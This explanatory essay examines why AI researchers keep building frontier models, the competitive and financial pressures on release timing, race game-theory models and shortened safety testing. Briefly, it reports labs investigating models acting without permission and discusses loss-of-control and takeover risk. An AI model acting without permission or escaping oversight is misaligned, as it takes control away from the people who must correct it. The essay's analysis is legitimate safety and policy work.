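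The date he gave makes this easier to understand, since Hinton would be over 120 in 2070. Bostrom's poll of AI researchers, which Khatchadourian calls unscientific, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. In 2015 most AI researchers could dismiss Bostrom's worries as remote, as Fermi had dismissed Szilard's in 1939.

Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, quotes Hinton saying that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The New York Times reported that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when asked about the dangers of his work, but no longer did. He told the paper that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have.

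Hinton therefore gave two explanations, eight years apart, and did not claim to have a good justification either time. In 2015 he set aside the usual arguments and cited curiosity. In 2023 he offered one of those arguments but called it an excuse. He has since become much less hopeless about politics. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he backed an open letter calling for such a regulator and for AI breaches to be made public.

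The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who had been writing for some years about what he calls the "Oppenheimer Principle", found the news of Hinton's resignation piquant. "Principle" is a strong word for a remark Oppenheimer made in his own defence. Still, Hinton's change of heart is consistent with it, because he began warning the public after the systems worked, which is when Oppenheimer said people start arguing.

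Most people who have invoked Oppenheimer since then were making a different point. In July 2026, *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) recirculated the film-maker's remark that AI researchers speak of their own "Oppenheimer moment", referring to how much AI will change. Two months later, the business commentator Galloway (2026) asked in *Oppenheimer, Inc* whether America in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He complained that a few companies take the profits from AI while the public bears the risks. Neither comparison has much to do with the pull of an interesting problem, whereas Hinton's does, and his is the one that evidence about researchers' motives can test.

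### How the builders rate the risk

AI researchers have thought about the dangers of their work, which makes Oppenheimer's remark harder to believe of them than of people who had not. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, the figure rose to 10 per cent.

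These numbers are rough impressions. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The survey also measured how dangerous researchers think AI is, not why they work on it. A researcher who says 5 per cent may enjoy the work too much to stop, may think the benefits are worth a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, or may not take the number very seriously. Rabi's answer to Fermi, that ten per cent isn't remote if you might die of it, applies in all three cases.

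Some people inside the frontier labs give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him saying that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. According to Nolan, Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, and he didn't mention curiosity. Both men still worked at Anthropic when they wrote this.

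Their statements don't fit Oppenheimer's idea that a sweet enough design ends the argument about whether anyone wants the result. But Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, has described a less obvious way that love of the work can end that argument. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that for a long time he minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe. He called this "motivated reasoning", which let him "keep doing the work I loved". He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time, but he could no longer believe this after ChatGPT came out.

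By Bengio's account, his attachment to an attractive problem made the danger look small, so he never had to choose between the problem and his scruples. If this is common, surveys will tend to miss it, because a researcher who is fooling himself will sincerely report a low risk, and his answer will look the same as that of a colleague who examined the risk and found little to fear. However, Bengio is describing his former self from memory, and he wants his readers to recognise themselves in the description.

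AI may not be technically sweet in Oppenheimer's sense. The hydrogen bomb design of 1951 was one clever idea that replaced a clumsy one. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks to find patterns in data, took off after 2010 because data had become plentiful and video-game processors cheap. Khatchadourian writes that this happened "without any profound theoretical breakthrough", after researchers had struggled for decades to get the technique to work. Some of them may find it beautiful that one simple method achieves so much when they make it bigger. But deep learning is also about as close as anyone has come to an inelegant design that plainly works, which didn't exist in 1951. People rushed to build it, which suggests that the pleasure of seeing something work is enough without elegance.

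### Reasons and excuses

The people who build AI usually start with the good it could do. At the 2015 conference Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, said his company planned first to "solve intelligence" and then to "use it to solve everything else". He spoke of artificial scientists working on climate change, disease and poverty. AI has since brought some benefits. Galloway, who mostly criticises the founders of AI companies, praises a model at the Cleveland Clinic that helped cut deaths from sepsis there by 41 per cent. He reckons the same model could save more than 140,000 lives a year across American healthcare.

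That is a good reason to build a sepsis detector, but a weaker one for building superintelligence or releasing a general-purpose model this month instead of next year. A believer in general AI can answer that it would do far more good than any narrow tool and that people will die if it is delayed, since sepsis alone kills about 350,000 Americans a year. This argument has merit, but anyone who relies on it should estimate how much extra risk a year's head start is worth, because otherwise the benefits could justify any speed.

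Hinton's "normal excuse" may be true without excusing much. It works only if AI would have arrived at about the same time and in about the same form without the person who offers it. That is hard for Hinton to claim, because he took up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, and people who keep working on an unpopular idea for decades are hard to replace. An engineer who joins a large company in 2026 can make the claim more plausibly. But an engineer who makes so little difference can't also claim to be doing much good by staying.

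The most serious defence is that careful people should lead AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI, thinks this is why his former colleagues keep going. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement in full. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves.

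Anyone who argues this way has to believe that a rival will build the technology if they don't, that they would be safer than the rival, and that the benefit of their care outweighs the harm of speeding up the race by joining it. Bengio disputes the claim to be safer. He says each American company presents itself as the only one that would deploy the technology morally, and at most one of them can be right. He thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely. Coxon objects to the underlying assumption that no better course is available. He is optimistic about coordination and thinks that agreements between American labs on pacing (slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up) have become more viable.

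One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to see what people do when the reason no longer applies. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that Germany had given up on the bomb, but most of his colleagues stayed. AI researchers can't be tested the same way because the AI race hasn't ended. The closest test is whether they would support limits that also bound their rivals, and many say they would. By Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September, Pachocki wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

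Someone using the race only as cover for curiosity would have no reason to ask for an end to it. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and a company in the lead might welcome a halt that kept it there. Nolan also reports that on 28 August, about a week before Pachocki's post, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. OpenAI would behave this way whether it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down but wouldn't do it alone, or had no intention of slowing down. Bengio takes the harsher view, writing that the heads of the big labs don't act like people who believe they have a choice.

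### Arguing during the work

Coxon's resignation on 8 September set off the loudest argument yet among people who build AI. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both of his former employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

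Coxon's statement is weak as whistleblowing because it doesn't reveal a concealed accident or a broken rule. That makes it better evidence about Oppenheimer's remark, since Coxon was objecting to the purpose of the work while it was going on, as the advisory committee had done in 1949. He told Axios (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Because he gave up those shares, it is difficult to dismiss his warning as a way of advertising how powerful Anthropic's models are.

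In a passage from Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon said that an "atmosphere of almost resignation" kept others in their jobs. They had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, gives a similar account in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the systems they are building.

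People who feel like this aren't captivated by a technically sweet problem. But Coxon and Benton, like Rotblat, are explaining the behaviour of people who made the opposite choice to theirs, and Benton is writing mostly about safety researchers, who are likely to worry more than their colleagues. Researchers who simply love the work have little reason to say so during a public row about extinction. Hubinger and Marks do confirm from inside the company that fear is widespread there, but nobody outside can say how much curiosity there is alongside it.

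David Robinson's departure has more to do with release. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he was responsible for the safety reports on a dozen OpenAI launches in his three and a half years at the company. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October, and told NPR's Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". He wanted frontier labs to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants, and thought OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care.

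Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models early so that it and society can learn from real use. In the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he calls this trial and error and says it "guarantees periodic failures" that grow larger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

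Oppenheimer was half apologising when he said that people go ahead first and argue afterwards. OpenAI does something similar on principle through iterative deployment. After a release, the company can change the next model or withdraw the current one, and it will know things that no committee could have guessed in advance. The policy makes sense as long as each failure is small enough to learn from. Before each launch, Robinson had to write down what the company knew about the dangers, so he was in a good position to judge whether the failures were still that small. He concluded that they were getting bigger.

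Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it had just received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany but lacked time and "people like you".

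The people most likely to follow Bengio's advice are the ones a worried outsider would most want inside the companies. Rotblat's departure didn't slow Los Alamos at all, though Coxon, unlike Rotblat, could at least explain himself. Benton compromised by moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, where he hopes to show that outside checks are possible. It is unclear whether any of these exits will change what the companies build. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated cases of models acting without permission, and that both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

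### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Critics of the comparison with the bomb have a good case, starting with the difference in goals. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay by an AI researcher, points out that the bomb was a clear target as soon as physicists heard about fission, whereas nobody can say exactly what the end result of AI research is supposed to be. The Manhattan Project also succeeded on a particular day, while AI companies improve their models continually and no single test has settled whether the technology works. Oppenheimer said that people argue after the technical success, but it isn't clear what would count as that success for AI, or when it would come.

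The critics can add that a bomb has one use, so a committee could sensibly ask whether the country should have it. People use the same AI model to write software, draft letters and look for new drugs. No single decision could cover all of these uses, and anyone who insisted on settling the rules first would have to settle them for a large part of the economy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that, for this reason, scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. Private companies lead the work, too, and no shared shock like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger.

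The motives differ as well. Interconnects argues that many people on the Manhattan Project believed they had to succeed or die, while many AI researchers are pushing for success even though it may hurt us. Nobody working on AI can point to an enemy like Hitler. Governments would also find AI harder to police than nuclear weapons, because bomb material gives off radiation, while training a powerful model looks much like any other heavy use of computers.

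These objections weaken the case for nuclear-style treaties more than they weaken Oppenheimer's remark. He was talking about how clever people behave when they see that something can be done, which doesn't depend on uranium being radioactive. Even against treaties, the objections aren't conclusive. In a study of how states verified nuclear agreements, one of the works Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker argues that checks on AI could become manageable if governments concentrated on the chips.

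The lack of a decisive test is the hardest objection to answer. Another model is always on the way, so an argument about AI is never wholly too late, the way Bush's was once the first hydrogen bomb had gone off. But it can always seem too early, as Szilard feared it would with the bomb, because when a technology improves in steps, no single step looks like the one to argue about.

The commercial difference strengthens the remark in one respect, because the head of an AI company can decide both to build a system and to sell it, while Oppenheimer could only advise Truman. The builders' enthusiasm therefore has a more direct effect. It also mixes with the wish for revenue and market share, which the physicists at Los Alamos didn't have to think about. Galloway, though angry at the founders, writes that the choice is now how to proceed with superintelligence, not whether to develop it. If the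 remark is right, people will be saying this by the time the public joins the discussion.

Secrecy seems at first to be the biggest difference between AI and the bomb, but the public can examine only what a company has released. Groves could keep a petition away from the president, whereas Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within about two days, according to another Fortune (2026) article. Still, Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems during internal use without anyone outside ever knowing. He thinks there will be little political will to restrain AI while its most advanced forms are invisible.

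Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because people can learn from the differences and from what went wrong. One of her examples is the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that AI developers can't safely leave their safety research until just before they succeed. Even with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, he expects the key ideas to leak and rival teams to stay close behind. A company that planned to build first and argue later would then have very little time to argue.

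## How do competition and money decide when a model is released?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The following month, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. If so, a company can release a model early even when its leaders would rather wait and aren't carried away by curiosity.

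### A game in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical game to show how this can happen. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which represents its talent and resources and lies between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

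A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. It ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the second team can overtake it by being less careful. The leader can work out its limit by looking at the choice from the second team's side:

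1. The leader picks a safety level *s*. To finish first, the second team must set its own safety below *s* − Δ.
2. If it does, its AI works with a probability just under *s* − Δ at best, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ.
3. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team gets 1 − *e* when that happens. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* − *se*.
4. Overtaking is therefore better only when *se* is greater than Δ, which means when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*.

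Armstrong and colleagues calculate the leader's highest possible level of safety as Δ/*e*, its lead (Δ) divided by the dislike of losing (*e*). If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and a dislike of losing of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the dislike is 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent, although nobody has become any better at building AI. In both cases, the leader would choose total safety if it could do so without losing.

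The number of teams doesn't appear in the formula. A leader with a lead of 0.2 is exactly as safe with four rivals as with one, because only the closest rival threatens it. But more teams usually means a smaller lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Averaging the risk over all the possible leads gives these results:

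| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Chance of disaster if the dislike of losing is 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Chance of disaster if the dislike of losing is 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Five teams that mildly dislike losing are about as dangerous as two that hate it.

These numbers depend heavily on how much speed a team gains by cutting safety. In the table, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If differences in capability could be ten times as large (μ = 10), the risk for two teams with a dislike of 1 would fall from 67 per cent to about 10 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that safety is cheap. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he first put the cost of the testing that new laws would require at a thousandth of the cost of training a model,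 then raised it to about 1 per cent after talking to people who work in AI labs. But they told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and delay is what matters in a race. His figure also covers only testing, which can show that a model is dangerous but doesn't make it safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and a dislike of 1, the risk would be 50 per cent instead of 67 if neither team knew its own capability or the other's. Frontier labs are closer to the more dangerous case, since anyone can compare their released models on public tests.

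### What the game leaves out

The teams in the game choose a safety level once, race once, and earn nothing along the way, whereas AI companies release a new model every few months and use the money from selling it to build the next. The game's winner is the first team to build the AI, so applying the game to release decisions assumes that the first company to reach customers gets most of the benefit. The teams also can't negotiate, and no government can enforce an agreement between them.

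*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the game also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. This is reasonable for human extinction, but in most failures the company responsible faces the lawsuits and loses the customers. Companies therefore have more reason to prevent ordinary failures than the game implies, and much less reason of their own to prevent a catastrophe that everyone would share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race in which coming first brings a large advantage. In its model, competitors deploy early however big the potential disaster is, although many people expect that a big enough one would make them wait.

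Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each keep developing a technology until they decide to stop for good. More development raises a firm's profits but also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 3 per cent, at a 2 per cent risk of disaster, a firm continues whatever its rival does. At a 4 per cent risk, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. When each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk of disaster equals the percentage gain in profits. Even a firm with no competitors would accept some risk before stopping.

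The outcome is much worse if news of a stop travels slowly. Neither firm then expects the other to notice its stop in time and follow, so both may go on until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too.

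The two models' conclusions about information are compatible because they concern different facts. Armstrong and colleagues worry about companies knowing how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh want companies to know quickly when a rival has stopped. Companies currently publish much more about their capabilities than about whether they have stopped. They release benchmark scores on the day of a launch, but outsiders have no reliable way to see that a company has stopped training.

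### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google held back a chatbot for years, then changed its mind within weeks. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* summarises a Wall Street Journal report about two Google researchers who had built a chatbot more than two years earlier. It was technically sweet and it worked, but Google didn't release it because executives feared that it could damage the company's reputation and its $200 billion search advertising business.

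OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, answered that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and so was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo inferred that Google had no plans to rush out its chatbot, LaMDA.

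That same month Google's leaders declared a "code red". Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that products might have to launch with lower scores on some company tests. Child safety still had to reach 100 per cent, but on fairness "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". One employee who tried Bard, the chatbot Google was preparing, called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking the company not to launch it.

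In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled members of her own team who had written that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google opened it to the public soon afterwards and called it an experiment. Gennai said the decision wasn't solely hers. She said she added to her reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards.

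Google had held back its chatbot because it feared for its search business, and after ChatGPT came out, the same fear led it to release the chatbot. Its executives can hardly have learned in a few weeks that chatbots were safer than they had thought, but they had learned that waiting could lose the company money. In the terms of the race model, ChatGPT wiped out Google's apparent lead and also made losing much worse, because a rival's chatbot could take customers away from Google's search engine.

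Bard was premature mainly in that it was unreliable. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, reports that a single mistake in Google's first demonstration of Bard wiped billions of dollars off the company's market value. Employees complained that Google had rushed the announcement to come out a day before Microsoft's. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes.

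Some people at Google thought the haste was healthy because the public should have new technology as soon as possible and feedback would improve it faster. Some also believed that Bard was safer than its competitors. Sam Schillace, an executive at Microsoft, made the commercial case more bluntly. In an email to colleagues, he called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems that the company could fix later, according to the New York Times report reproduced on the blog apicciano. That rule is sensible for errors like a wrong figure in a demonstration, but it is terrible when nobody can undo the mistake.

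After OpenAI's launch started the rush, Google spoke of "recalibrating" the risk it would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that this obviously meant increasing it, and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

### Less time for testing

Two years later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but got only days for a newer model, o3. OpenAI reportedly wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) adds the Chinese company DeepSeek to the list of rivals and reports that eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, described the change. "This is when we should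 be more cautious, not less," one of them said, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Company documents give a more mixed picture. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected every published figure for how long outside testers had with a model before its release. Some of the entries are:

| Model | Released | Outside testing before release |
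|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Experts recruited from about seven months before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About two and a half months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days (METR) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days (UK AI Security Institute) |
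| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) |

The author compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it. The entries aren't strictly comparable, because different organisations were testing for different dangers and the figure for GPT-4 counts from when OpenAI began looking for testers. METR had access to o3 for weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the report of only "days", although the people who complained may have been doing other tests.

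Still, the big drop is hard to explain away, because it came in 2024, before the newspaper story, and outside testers have since usually had between a few days and three weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. Only GPT-5 came close, with METR having access to a version of it four weeks before the release. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

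A company can have legitimate reasons to shorten a test: it may have automated the test, or the new model may differ little from the last. But automation doesn't help a tester who needs more time to design an experiment. The release is then premature in that nobody has adequately tested the model's dangers, even if the model works well for customers.

### Safety frameworks with a way out

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When the publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the shorter tests, a spokesperson pointed to the company's safety framework, which it had updated that month.

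The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already had a similar provision. If a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

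There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a reckless company has already released a dangerous model, a careful one may achieve nothing by holding back a similar one. A company that says beforehand that it might release its model in that situation is also more honest than one that promises to hold out and then gives in.

But the clauses make one company's safety depend on another's, which is how the leader gets into trouble in the race model. If two companies have the same clause, a lapse by one allows the other to relax. Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a race to the bottom, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until nobody gains by cutting further. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, at the moment when it most wants to find that they aren't. And neither company's clause obliges it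 to become more cautious when a competitor does, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms would stop if they saw a rival stop.

Anthropic then weakened its policy in February 2026. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, blames competitive pressure, which is plausible but hard to confirm from outside the company. Around the same time, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's technology in autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August. So Anthropic was loosening its general commitments while keeping a specific one that cost it government business. A specific commitment may be easier to keep because everyone can see when the company breaks it.

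Most recently, however, an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills in November 2026 that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). The race model doesn't predict this, at least while OpenAI's rivals are close behind. One possible reason is that failures had become more damaging to the company itself, an effect the model leaves out.

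### Revenue and shareholders

In the figures it published for its share sale, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. At a steady rate, that is growth of about 23 per cent a month. If all of the growth depended on new models, releasing every one of them a month later would have cost the company roughly $3 billion in that quarter. That estimate is probably too high, since new customers also sign up for old models, but it leaves out customers who would have gone to a competitor and stayed there.

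Anthropic also has public shareholders now. According to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), the November sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. People who buy shares at such a price expect a lot of growth, and a company that holds back a model has to explain that decision to them.

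Anthropic has some legal protection because it is a public benefit corporation, which means it has to balance its shareholders' interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the sale that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this. The status allows managers to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much or when.

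Investors want some caution as well as speed. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes listed what a serious AI failure could cost shareholders, including legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployment and the loss of business customers' trust. An investor who shares these concerns wants the company to test enough to avoid a scandal, and regards any further delay as a loss. That gives reasonable protection against failures that lead to lawsuits. It gives less protection against a danger that is unlikely in any given year but would hurt everyone, because most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

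Employees at both companies told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), which summarises the story, describes leaders focused on growth, investment and the race with China. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

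According to the same report, both companies have models far more powerful than anything they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. This is the best evidence that revenue alone doesn't decide when a model is released, since those models would otherwise be on sale. But a company could also profit from keeping a model to itself, and some insiders would like to reserve the strongest systems for internal use and sell products built with them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this wouldn't reduce the risk, because the risk comes from developing the technology and not from selling it. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

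### Is there a race with China?

Companies often justify speed by pointing to China, an argument that can also serve their own interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have used it since 2017, when Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, a California bill would have made companies test powerful models before releasing them, and opponents warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

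The evidence that China was racing towards AGI is weak. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading practical uses of AI through the economy. The government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious attempt would require. Several Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have much less money. Zhipu AI, one of the better known, had raised about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China isn't obviously behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public.

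That qualification matters because a secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that China might start racing because Americans keep saying it already is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. In the race model's terms, talk of an enemy increases the dislike of losing, and that alone makes the leader less safe.

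A company can also face Chinese competition even if there is no national race to AGI. DeepSeek offers models that customers can download, and OpenAI rushed in 2025 partly in response. But most of the rivals in these stories are American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. If that is right, the US government could relieve the pressure to release early by imposing the same rules on nearly all the leading competitors. Chinese competition would then be a weaker excuse for having no rules than the companies suggest.

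In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander questions whether it matters who develops a technology first. With electricity and cars, a few inventors got rich, other countries caught up, and the balance of power hardly changed. He thinks AI is different only if it can improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes permanent, and in that case the winner would need to know how to control it. People who think AI is too ordinary to worry about therefore can't consistently argue that winning the race is too important to risk a delay.

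Some of his readers disagreed. One, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, answered that the American lead in cars lasted until about the 1960s, through two world wars, and argued that a country far enough ahead has room to slow down and work on safety. The race formula implies the same, since a bigger lead allows a higher safety level. But the lead helps only if the leader slows down, and a leader that releases each model as soon as possible to protect its position never does. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, challenges supporters of racing to say what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China, if they then stood by while China caught up.

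### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) is more hopeful about competition. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and making its rivals want to copy them. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once they are published, and published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. Recruitment matters most in his account. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

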